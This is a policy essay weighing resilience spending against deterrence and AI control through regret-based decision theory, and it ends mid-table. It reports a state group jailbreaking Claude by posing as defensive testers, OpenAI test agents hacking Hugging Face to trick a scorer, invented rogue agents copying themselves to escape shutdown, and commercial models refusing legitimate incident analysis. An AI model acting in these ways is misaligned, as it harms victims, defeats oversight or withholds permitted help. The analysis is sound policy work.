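# Resilience as a no-regrets policy when the AI threat may come from states or from rogue systems

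## The decision and the meaning of "no-regrets"

In public policy, a "no-regrets" measure is one a government would be glad to have taken however the future turns out. The phrase spread through climate policy in the early 1990s, when governments were arguing over how far the planet would warm. By 2025, people working on the security risks of artificial intelligence (AI) had adopted it. They mostly apply it to preparation, such as contingency plans and exercises, but the same argument extends to tougher computer systems and spare equipment. Preparation looks attractive because governments have reason to fear attacks involving AI but do not agree on who, or what, would carry them out.

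The attacker might be an AI that a hostile state directs against others and that does what the state intends. Or it might be a rogue AI, which pursues harmful aims that its developers and operators did not intend and do not control.

### A fixed budget and no agreed odds

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend over the next five years on defence against AI attacks, which could come from a rival state or a rogue system. It has three options and cannot fund them all in full. It could focus on the rival, for example by improving its intelligence about the rival's AI programme and building the means to retaliate. It could focus on rogue AI, paying for inspectors at AI companies and for ways to find and shut down a system that has escaped its operators' control. Or it could protect the likely targets, so that power, water and hospitals hold up better under attack from either source.

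The textbook method is to buy whatever prevents the most expected harm per pound, but this requires a probability for each kind of attack, and here nobody can agree on the probabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the record of a forum in Washington the previous September, lists forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work). Some put it within the decade and some ten to twenty years off, while other people think the idea is too muddled or too distant to deserve a policymaker's time. People also disagree about whether a very capable system would obey those who run it. Decision analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on how actions lead to outcomes.

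The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

The case for resilience is an attempt to avoid that dilemma. If some purchases are useful whoever attacks, the government can make those first while it continues to debate how likely each threat is. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue similarly in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that because nobody can know the path AI will take, leaders should look for practical steps now, whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology.

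### Four futures

A future is one possible way the world turns out. Decision theorists call this a "state", but here "state" means a country. A state and a rogue AI system may each attack or not, which gives four futures. An electricity grid can serve as the target in all of them.

In the future with neither attacker, the government spends the money and no AI attack comes. The worst thing to hit the grid in those years is an ice storm that brings down lines across two counties. Ordinary crime, including crime by people who use AI tools, continues in all four futures.

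In the scenario where the threat is a rival government's AI, a hostile state in a territorial dispute uses AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to find flaws in the control software of its neighbour's substations, then cuts the power on the night its ships sail. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that state hackers have already disabled the electrical grids of Ukrainian cities without AI. AI might let a state do such things far more often. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease the shortage. Bengio and colleagues report that groups with ties to states already use AI tools in cyber operations, though the evidence comes from AI companies' analyses of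 their own systems.

In the rogue AI future, an AI system can cause harm without a hostile state being involved. In an invented example, a software company runs an AI agent to maintain its customers' systems. The agent copies itself onto outside servers, where the company cannot switch it off, and then breaks into a grid operator's network to secure electricity for those servers, causing blackouts as a side effect. Speakers at the Washington forum described the mechanism behind this kind of case: a system optimised to reach goals in a competitive setting may deceive people or avoid shutdown if doing so helps it keep operating.

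In the last future, both a state and a rogue system attack, which can start with a theft. A rival's intelligence service steals the weights of a leading AI model (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). Bernardi and colleagues count theft among the reasons not to rely on developers' safeguards, and add that a small team with the weights can cheaply remove some of those safeguards. The service does so and uses the model to attack a neighbour's power grid. The model follows orders for a week, then continues after being ordered to stop and spreads into networks the thieves did not choose, including some in their own country. The victim now faces both a hostile government and an AI system that the government cannot stop.

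The scheme is crude and has no separate category for terrorist groups with a capable model. Bernardi and colleagues think such groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they have less to fear from retaliation. But a government that worries about terrorists has one more reason to protect its grid, so leaving them out does not overstate the case for resilience.

### What an electricity company buys

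Resilience is the ability to resist, absorb and recover from an attack or a failure. It covers hardening and recovery capacity, which an electricity company pays for in different ways.

Hardening means taking measures beforehand to make an attack less likely to succeed or spread. For example, an electricity company might move the computers that open and close its circuit breakers onto a network that is inaccessible from the office email system, delete former suppliers' logins, and require a second engineer to confirm any remote command that would black out a whole district.

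Recovery capacity is the ability to keep essential services running in a reduced form and to restore them after damage. The company builds it by keeping spare transformers, training crews to operate substations by hand, and rehearsing how to restart the grid after a total blackout. When most of a city has no power, the company can still supply hospitals and water pumps from whatever generation is left.

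Some purchases don't fit neatly into either category. A clean copy of the control software in a safe counts as recovery capacity only if the company protects it as carefully as the original, because an intruder who can wipe the original will also look for the copy.

Bernardi and colleagues classify the same measures by when they interrupt the harm. Society can avoid a harmful use of AI by making it harder or costlier, defend against it so that the use does less initial harm, or remedy the damage afterwards. Hardening is mostly defence, while recovery capacity is mostly remedy, which in their examples includes backup power for hospitals and drills for rebooting the power grid. They use "resilience" more broadly, to mean a society's whole capacity to spot risks from AI, choose responses and check whether the responses work. That capacity matters, but it is much harder to price than equipment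 such as a power transformer.

They also draw a parallel with climate change. Controls on what AI developers build are like emissions cuts, which tackle the problem at its source, while measures that limit the harm from AI once it has spread are like adapting to the warming that happens anyway.

### From climate policy to AI policy

The term "no-regrets" has the same origin. At the start of the 1990s, the United States government thought global warming might be a grave threat, but scientists were unsure of its size and the remedies looked expensive. The administration of George H. W. Bush refused binding limits on emissions and adopted a "no regrets" policy instead. Its national plan of December 1992 collected measures that were worthwhile regardless of warming because they saved energy or cut air pollution. The core of the plan was voluntary schemes such as Green Lights, which promoted efficient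 lighting. If warming proved mild, the country would still have cleaner air and lower electricity bills.

The plan forecast that its measures would hold emissions in 2000 to between 1.4 and 6 per cent above their 1990 level, compared with 13 per cent without them. Emissions actually rose by about 14 per cent. The Clinton administration, which had expanded the programmes, blamed unexpected economic growth and Congress's failure to fund them in full. The efficient lighting may well have paid for itself, but it was not enough as a climate policy. A government could likewise adopt every no-regrets measure against AI attack and still lose its power grid.

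Others soon applied the label to different policies. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, used it for removing government interventions in markets, on the ground that such reforms were worth making "even if we have nothing to fear from climate change". Energy-saving programmes and deregulation have little in common, but supporters of each could call theirs no-regrets because they counted different things as benefits.

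The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines a no-regret option as one whose benefits exceed its costs, not counting any climate damage the option prevents. A glossary from NAB, Vanuatu's national climate advisory board, defines the term more simply as "measures worth doing anyway".

The IPCC argues that such bargains can go untaken, despite economists' doubts, because markets have faults and some benefits never show up in market prices. This applies rather well to electricity. When the grid fails, the power company loses some sales, but its customers may lose far more, so the company has too little incentive to buy spare transformers. The IPCC also warned that analysts had used the concept in different ways and had usually left out some of the costs of implementing a policy. A resilience budget could easily omit staff time, retraining and the upkeep of idle equipment.

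Planners who deal with floods and droughts needed their own version, for measures that adapt to warming rather than prevent it. The UK Climate Impacts Programme's *Identifying adaptation options* (2007) recommended such measures. ClimateXChange (2023), a Scottish research centre, quotes the programme's definition of them as measures that deliver net benefits "whatever the extent of future climate change". The standard example, which appears in ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, is repairing leaking water pipes, which saves water today and helps in any future drought. ClimateXChange uses a separate label, "low-regret", for actions that cost relatively little and bring relatively large benefits under the climates that forecasters predict, though these actions can still result in a net loss.

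CCCEP's *Adaptation in the UK*, from a British university centre for climate economics, says that no-regrets options are often available and that only a few cases require a choice between options that could turn out badly wrong. It is doubtful that the same holds for AI, because an attacker, unlike a warming climate, can respond to a defence.

The forum in Washington shows what the phrase has come to mean in AI policy. On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, brought about 80 people from government, national security, industry, universities and civil society to the United States Capitol to discuss questions including which "no-regrets" actions the government could take. The Federation describes these as steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity "without requiring confident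 predictions about AI timelines or outcomes". Participants counted contingency planning and wargaming among these steps because they let officials practise handling an AI crisis before one happens, which is useful whether or not AGI is close.

The IPCC asked whether a measure's benefits exceed its costs, without counting the danger averted. The forum's test is whether a step can be justified without a forecast, and it does not include cost. The omission hardly matters for wargames, which are cheap. It matters more for something like a permanent coordination hub for AI risk, one of the options the Federation later listed, which would need staff and money every year whether or not a crisis came. The forum met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what they heard but not who said it, so outsiders cannot tell which speakers had weighed the costs.

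### Three claims under one label

Somebody who calls resilience "no-regrets" may be claiming that it is worth its cost in every future, that little is lost if it turns out to be the wrong policy, or that it is the right policy no matter who attacked. One of these claims can be true when another is false, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A measure is no-regrets in the strict sense if its benefits cover its cost in every future, including the one with no AI attack. If *c* is the cost, *b* is the benefits in ordinary times (shorter storm outages, fewer successful ransomware attacks) and *a* is the extra damage the measure prevents in a given future, then *b* + *a* ≥ *c* must hold in all four futures. With neither attacker, *a* is zero, so *b* alone must cover the cost, which is the IPCC's accounting rule. A measure that meets this condition also passes in the other three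 futures, provided it never makes an attack worse, which would make *a* negative. Even a measure that passes in all four can leave regret as decision analysts define it, the gap between the chosen option and the best one available, if the same money would have done more good elsewhere.

A low-regret measure is worthwhile in every scenario with an attack and costs little if no attack comes. Suppose the electricity company's yearly restart drill costs £5 million and saves £3 million in an ordinary year through quicker repairs after storms. If neither attacker strikes, the drill costs the company a net £2 million that year, which most governments would accept. What counts as "little" is a judgement, though, so advocates should give the figure when they call a measure low-regret.

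An attribution-agnostic response is an action that makes sense after an attack, whoever carried it out. A RAND exercise gives the idea some support. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected, but also wanted a response plan whoever was responsible. However, a measure that is right after any attack can still be a poor purchase if none comes.

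A duplicate control centre for the national grid, with its own staff and communications, could take over within minutes. In this invented example, it costs £400 million and saves £100 million in ordinary times, because the main centre occasionally floods or catches fire. In any of the three futures with an AI attack, it prevents a further £900 million of damage, which leaves it £600 million ahead. The switch is attribution-agnostic, because the engineers who make it do not need to know whether a foreign government or a runaway system took down the main centre. With neither attacker, the duplicate centre loses £300 million, so it fails the strict test and is hardly cheap.

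The government might still be right to build the centre. On these figures it breaks even on average if the chance of an attack is one in three, so anyone who argues for it has to take a position on the odds, which the parties could not agree on.

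## How the two attackers differ and what they share

Security planners start from a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, what it can do, how it gets in and what would stop it. A government worried about AI needs at least two, one for a rival government's AI and one for a rogue AI. Spending on resilience helps against both only where the two models overlap.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company, which makes the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group got round Claude's safety features by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. It then used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions,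 chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself.

The other incident had no government behind it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents were pursuing a narrow goal, which was to succeed at ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. This is a mild example of rogue AI, because the agents' instructions for the test were to attack software. But OpenAI did not intend them to attack Hugging Face or know that they were doing so.

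### Aims, means and fears

The table compares the two attackers. Its rogue AI column relies more on argument than on evidence, because there are few cases to study.

| Feature | Rival government's AI | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Officials choose them: secrets, territory, leverage | A by-product of training; perhaps trivial, perhaps unknown |
| Patience | Can hold access unused for years | Uncertain |
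| Resources | A budget, spies, laboratories, its own data centres | What its operators gave it, plus what it can steal, rent or earn |
| Dependence on computing hardware | Loses one tool among many if the hardware stops | Stops too, unless copies run elsewhere |
| Fear of retaliation | Has cities, trade and leaders to lose | Has little to lose except its own operation |
| Openness to negotiation | Has diplomats, and can usually order a halt | May not reply, and nobody knows how to hold it to a promise |
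| Need for surviving people and infrastructure | Needs its own, and may want the victim's intact | Needs electricity and repairs for now |

Defenders usually infer what an intruder wants from what it touches. GTG-1002 chose typical espionage targets, but the Hugging Face intruder's choices were odd. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a human attacker could sell. OpenAI at first thought its agents were after the answers to the test. Six weeks after the attack, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that had read the agents' transcripts, gave a different explanation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).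 They said the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. A defender with only the server logs would have had little chance of guessing that motive.

It is harder to say which attacker is more patient. A state can break into a network and leave the access unused until a crisis. A rogue system might also wait, since software does not age, but the longer it waits, the more chances its operators have to find and delete it, so it may do better to hurry. The July agents were fast. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the victim's reconstruction of about 17,600 attacker actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. But GTG-1002 also handed most of its work to an AI, so machine speed alone does not rule out a government attacker.

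Both attackers need computing hardware, but a state that loses a data centre still has its intelligence officers and older tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. The victim of a hostile government cannot count on the operator of the attacking system to disable it.

Threats and bargains are also better suited to states. It is hard to see what a government could threaten a rogue AI with other than shutdown, which the government would attempt anyway. Negotiation may be slightly more promising than threats. It would be easy to give a good test score to an AI system that wanted nothing else, but someone would first have to know that this was all it wanted and that its other copies did not want something else.

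The last row of the table matters most for the worst attacks. A government that releases a contagious disease risks infecting its own people, and one that wants its neighbour's ports has a reason not to wreck them. A rogue AI cannot fall ill, but it needs electricity, spare parts and the people who provide them, so it has a reason to leave power stations alone. That reason weakens as machines take over more of the maintenance, and it doesn't protect a hospital or a suburb that no data centre relies on. A planner who assumes a state attacker may therefore expect too little damage.

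### Five ways in

A hostile state and a rogue AI may have little in common in their aims, but either would have to get into the systems it wants to use or damage, and both could use most of the same ways in.

Software flaws are the clearest example, since either attacker can exploit them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the dataset-processing software to run the intruder's code on one of the company's machines. A spy could have uploaded the same file, and Hugging Face's fixes stopped any attacker from using those two weaknesses.

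From that machine the intruder collected credentials, the passwords and digital keys that people and programs log in with, and moved to other parts of the company's network. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedy is the same when AI is involved, and that defenders should still give each account only the access it needs, make credentials expire quickly, and watch for program accounts that start to behave strangely. It describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new but its techniques as familiar. The piece is a short commentary on one incident, though Hugging Face's own list of repairs is consistent with it.

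Attackers can also come in through suppliers and other outside companies. The July agents set up a base on a service that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs had left unsecured (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face is itself a supplier to the many developers who download models from it. If the agents had tampered with those models, the harm could have spread to people who had never heard of the attack. Hugging Face checked its public models and software packages and found no sign of tampering.

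Either attacker could also get in with an employee's help. A state can bribe or threaten the employee, and a rogue system could pay or deceive them. GTG-1002 did roughly the reverse, with people deceiving an AI into helping them. The electricity company requires a second engineer to confirm any command that would black out a district. This rule works against a corrupt engineer, a gullible one and an AI assistant that has taken instructions from the wrong person.

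The overlap is smaller for biological materials. A rogue AI trying to cause an epidemic would need somebody to make the DNA and grow the organism. A company that sells DNA to order can refuse to supply a dangerous sequence, whoever the customer is. But a state may have its own laboratories and machines and never place an order. Screening DNA orders therefore defends against rogue systems, terrorists, and states that lack the equipment or want to use a commercial purchase to conceal their involvement.

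### What makes a defence attacker-neutral

A defence is attacker-neutral if it helps whether the attacker is a state or a rogue AI system. To do that, it must either secure an entry point that both use or reduce the damage an attack causes.

The alternatives to resilience are to change the attacker's mind or to take away its means. Changing its mind requires fear or a bargain, and states and rogue systems differ in what they fear and what bargains they would accept. For example, a threat to blockade a country's ports would not deter a rogue system. Taking away the attacker's means depends on who controls them. A cloud company can switch off a server that a rogue system has rented, but this does little harm to a government with its own data centres.

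Both attackers need computing hardware, but restricting exports of advanced chips would not necessarily weaken both. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an American company's infrastructure, in the country that would have imposed the restrictions, so the restrictions would not have affected them.

A defence can meet the condition and still fail against one of the two attackers. For example, an intrusion alarm may cover the right entry point but be set to detect the wrong behaviour. If its designers expect thieves to copy customer lists, it may not go off when an agent reads cybersecurity datasets.

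Recovery also has limits. Backups can restore deleted files and a spare transformer can restore power, but nothing can make information secret again once a spy has read it. GTG-1002 was after information, so recovery capacity would have done little for its victims, who would have had to rely mainly on hardening. A budget spent mainly on recovery therefore favours defence against sabotage over defence against espionage.

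### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The differences between the attackers become a problem when officials must respond before they know which one they face. Smith and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, designed an exercise around this problem, with a scenario called Robot Insurgency. They ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

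RAND's table lists 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between sessions. Two of the 14 participants in the first session were officials, as were all 11 in the last.

The exercise opened with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. Participants had to recommend a response and say how to prevent another attack.

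The story then jumped forward a week. Investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. Participants reviewed their earlier advice and considered what to do next.

In all four sessions, participants tried to guess the culprit during the first turn because their advice depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

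The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, and a wrong guess about the attacker would be harmful either way. If the agents were rogue, threats would drive away a government whose help the United States urgently needed. If China was the attacker, an offer of cooperation would give it time and perhaps information about American defences.

Participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive measures. This suggests that resilience has a benefit beyond lower repair costs. If water and power stay on after the first attack, officials are under less pressure to act before the investigators have finished. The exercise did not test this, but it is a plausible reading of what the participants said.

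Some responses did not depend on the culprit, and participants called these "no-regret" options. They listed three:

- hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

None of these responses depends on knowing who the attacker is. The plans probably do little harm if they prove unnecessary, but isolating a data centre can do a lot. If the centre turns out to be clean, the government has needlessly cut off every hospital and bank that relied on it. Hardening is sensible against either kind of attacker, but a week into a crisis is a poor time to start, and participants stressed the need to build resilience beforehand. They wanted secure communications and backup systems for services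 such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted better ways to attribute attacks and to shut down particular machines, though these last two investments have problems of their own.

The exercise is fairly thin evidence for resilience. It records opinions that participants formed in a two-hour game, and nobody measured whether any of the responses would have worked. The participants asked how the emergency measures would affect the economy but did not have the figures. Smith and colleagues often attribute a view to "many participants" without a count, so a reader cannot tell a near-consensus from a vocal minority. They also chose to emphasise loss of control over AI in the scenario, so the rogue agents in the second turn are not evidence of how likely such an attack is.

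RAND has suggested that later runs might give participants rapid attribution, or a scenario in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Comparing groups with and without that investment would help most, but this has not yet been done. If the groups with better-protected infrastructure waited longer before confronting China, that would be evidence that resilience gives a country more time.

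### Hugging Face without a suspect

Hugging Face faced a real unattributed attack, though on a far smaller scale. Wolf dated the intrusion to 11–13 July 2026, according to Paganini's (2026) summary of Reuters reporting. The company's monitoring software, which uses language models to separate serious warnings from routine ones, raised the alarm. Wolf told the BBC that about 17,000 attacks arrived from different internet addresses in a very short time, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI hack was just the beginning, Hugging Face warns*. At first the company did not know where they were coming from.

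The company went ahead anyway. Its engineers closed the weaknesses in the dataset software, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. They then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, tightened the rules on what could run on their systems and changed the alerts so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes on any day, including a Saturday like 11 July. The company hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 16 July it disclosed the attack to the public and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

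The repairs did not require anyone to know who the attacker was. This is the case's best real support for attribution-agnostic responses, although the attacker was fairly gentle. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of its actions failed. An attacker trying to destroy data or cut off a service would have been a much harder test of the same repairs.

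Hugging Face was also unprepared for AI models refusing to help with its investigation. Its staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, later identified as Anthropic's. The models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, and their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when Hugging Face said it would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a suitable model tested and ready before an incident. This advice applies whoever the attacker is, but a water company or a small hospital may have neither the hardware nor the staff to follow it.

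Hugging Face was less accurate about the attacker than about the repairs it needed. In its disclosure of 16 July, it described an autonomous system of AI agents and named no suspect. It did not know which model powered the agents and mentioned two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken, or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both suggest an outsider misusing somebody else's model. In fact, the agents were running inside OpenAI on a combination of its own models, including one it had never released.

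According to OpenAI's August report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried that the attack might have affected its own data. Reuters had earlier put the first conversation at around 20 July, in a story that OpenAI said contained several inaccuracies, which it did not specify. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

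On the same day, 20 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was still talking about human attackers. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that he believed the company had caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". Forlini also reported the company's assessment that the agent seemed to have acted without any human starting or directing it, so Hugging Face may not have had a settled view. Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) that the company had not publicly attributed the attack. On 21 July, eight days after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

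Attribution then changed the parts of the response that involved other people. OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack, became a partner in the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work without the usual restrictions. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the evidence had led to a Chinese intelligence service instead, the engineers would have made much the same repairs, but the American government would have had a diplomatic dispute to manage.

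*Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, from The National CIO Review, reports that Anthropic responded to GTG-1002 by banning the accounts involved, notifying the affected organisations and passing its findings to government agencies and industry partners. Banning accounts works against a group that rents its AI from a company that can see what its customers do. It would have been no use against OpenAI's agents, which were not anyone's customers.

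In both cases, the decisive evidence about the attacker came from an AI developer. Anthropic could examine the accounts that had used Claude, and OpenAI could examine its internal records, but the targets had access to neither. If a government, or a rogue system that has copied itself, runs a model on machines it controls, there may be no developer with records to search, and the victim could wait far longer than Hugging Face did to learn who had attacked it.

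## Comparing options by regret

Hugging Face could repair its systems without knowing who had attacked them. A government choosing its defences before any attack knows even less, but still needs to rank them. It can do this without agreed probabilities by comparing regret, the difference between the outcome of the option it chose and that of the best option given what happened. If a government spends on deterring its rival and then loses £110 billion to a rogue AI, when the best programme would have limited the loss to £40 billion, its regret is £70 billion.

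The American statistician Leonard Savage put the idea forward in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). The formula here follows Savage (1972), *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, except that Savage worked with income where a defence planner works with losses. If *L*(*x*, *f*) is the loss from option *x* in future *f*, the regret is

*R*(*x*, *f*) = *L*(*x*, *f*) − min *L*(*y*, *f*),

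where the minimum is the smallest loss that any option *y* on the menu would have produced in that future. The menu is the set of options under comparison. Regret is never negative, and in every future at least one option has a regret of zero.

Under the minimax regret rule, the government finds each option's largest regret over all the futures, then chooses the option for which that figure is smallest. In symbols, it chooses *x* to minimise the maximum of *R*(*x*, *f*) over *f*.

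Savage avoided the word "regret" because he thought it was charged with emotion and likely to suggest that people always learn how large their mistake was. A government might well not learn this, since it would have to know how the programmes it rejected would have performed.

The government could also compare its options by two other rules. Under the textbook method, it compares their expected losses, multiplying each loss by the probability of its future and adding up the results. Under the worst-case rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, it chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Like minimax regret, the worst-case rule needs no probabilities.

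### A worked example

The government with a fixed budget was choosing between deterring the rival, controlling AI systems at home, building resilience and doing nothing. The table gives invented losses in billions of pounds, with the regret in brackets. Each programme costs £10 billion, and the losses include that cost.

| Option | Neither | Rival | Rogue | Both | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
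| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 100 (60) | 100 (60) | 180 (90) | 90 |
| Deterrence | 10 (10) | 40 (0) | 110 (70) | 140 (50) | 70 |
| AI control | 10 (10) | 110 (70) | 40 (0) | 140 (50) | 70 |
| Resilience | 10 (10) | 60 (20) | 60 (20) | 90 (0) | 20 |

A rival state or a rogue AI system, acting alone, does 100 units of damage to an unprepared country. Deterrence cuts the rival's damage to 30 but does nothing about a rogue system, so if the attacker is a rogue system, the country suffers the full 100 and the government has also spent 10. AI control, for the same spending, cuts a rogue system's damage to 30 but does nothing about the rival. Resilience cuts the damage from either attacker to 50.

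The regret in brackets is an option's loss minus the smallest loss in the same column. In the rival column, the smallest loss is 40, from deterrence, so resilience has a regret of 60 − 40 = 20 and AI control has a regret of 110 − 40 = 70. Across the columns, the largest regret for resilience is 20, far below the 90, 70 and 70 of the other options.

The government would still regret choosing resilience in three of the four futures. If neither attacker struck, the regret would be 10, because resilience costs 10 and would return nothing. If only one struck, the regret would be 20. Resilience is therefore a low-regret measure, not strictly a no-regrets one. Stress-testing is needed to show how well this result holds under other assumptions about the losses.

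Resilience is also the best option here under the worst-case rule, with a largest loss of 90 against 140 for its nearest competitors. But a loss that no option can prevent could change that result. Suppose that in the future with neither attacker, the country goes through a recession that does 200 of damage whatever the government chooses. Doing nothing now has a largest loss of 200 and every programme has a largest loss of 210, so a government following the worst-case rule would abandon all its defences to save 10. The regrets stay the same, because the recession adds the same amount to every option. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) lists the property that the worst-case rule lacks as "bonus invariance", which means that a bonus or penalty that arrives regardless of the choice should not affect the choice.

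Savage had a simpler objection to the worst-case rule, which he illustrated with a man whose ladder may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. If he uses the old one, he loses 10 if it breaks and gains 1 if it holds. If he only wants to limit his worst loss, he will throw the old ladder away however strongly his tests suggest it is sound, because no test can rule out a loss greater than 1. A government that followed the same rule would get no use from its intelligence services.

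Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the worst-case rule with minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329, or about 4 per cent lower, under minimax regret. That difference is too small to settle the choice between the rules, and random costs may not closely resemble those of defence programmes.

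### When the government has a view about the attacker

Resilience is the best option in the table for a government that has no idea which attacker to expect. If it has some idea, it can calculate how confident it would need to be before choosing another option.

Suppose that exactly one attacker will strike and that *p* is the probability that it is the rival. The expected losses are then:

- deterrence: 40*p* + 110(1 − *p*) = 110 − 70*p*
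- AI control: 110*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 70*p*
- resilience: 60
- doing nothing: 100

Resilience has a lower expected loss than deterrence when 60 is less than 110 − 70*p*, where *p* is the chance that the attacker is the rival. This holds when *p* is below 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Resilience also has a lower expected loss than AI control when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent, so it has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between these two values.

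This range is wide enough that people who disagree about the odds may all fall inside it. An official who says 40 per cent and one who says 65 per cent can both choose resilience without settling their disagreement. But someone who is confident about the attacker should choose otherwise. At 90 per cent, deterrence has an expected loss of 47, which is 13 lower than that of resilience. On these figures, resilience is the worse option for anyone with good evidence that the threat comes from one side, even if it is described as "no-regrets".

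The same arithmetic covers the chance that no attack comes. If the two attackers are equally likely and never strike together, resilience beats doing nothing when the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. Below that, it saves less on average than the 10 it costs.

Expected regret ranks the options in the same order as expected loss. The best achievable loss in each future is the same for every option, so subtracting it to get regret lowers every option's average by the same amount. The ranking can differ only when the government compares the options by their largest regret instead of their average.

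Savage suggested also using the rule in groups whose members want the same outcome but disagree about the odds, as ministers in a divided cabinet might. Each member works out how much worse every option looks to them than their favourite. The group then chooses the option for which the largest of these gaps is smallest. Suppose one minister puts the chance that the attacker is the rival at 90 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. The first prefers deterrence and the second prefers AI control, and each rates the other's choice 56 worse than their own. Both rate resilience only 13 worse than their favourite, so it is the compromise.

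Savage saw faults in this approach. An opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or a hundred do, and members can exaggerate the odds they report to pull the group towards the option they prefer. Still, the approach describes something cabinets do anyway, and is perhaps the most natural reading of the claim that hawks on China and people worried about rogue AI can agree on resilience.

### How an option nobody chooses can change the result

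The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the regrets of all the others, because regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one available.

A fifth option, a mixed programme that splits the money between deterrence and resilience, has losses of 10, 45, 85 and 110. It does not beat the best of the original four in any future, so their regrets do not change. Its largest regret is 45, in the rogue future, so resilience still has the lowest maximum regret, at 20.

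Now add a pre-emptive option, an operation to disable the rival's AI programme before it can attack. Its losses are 60, 0, 150 and 160. If the rival was going to attack, the operation prevents all the damage and, by assumption, brings gains that cover its cost. If nobody was going to attack, the government has picked a fight for nothing. (Such an operation could also change the odds of attack, which the table holds fixed.)

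| Option | Neither | Rival | Rogue | Both | Largest regret |
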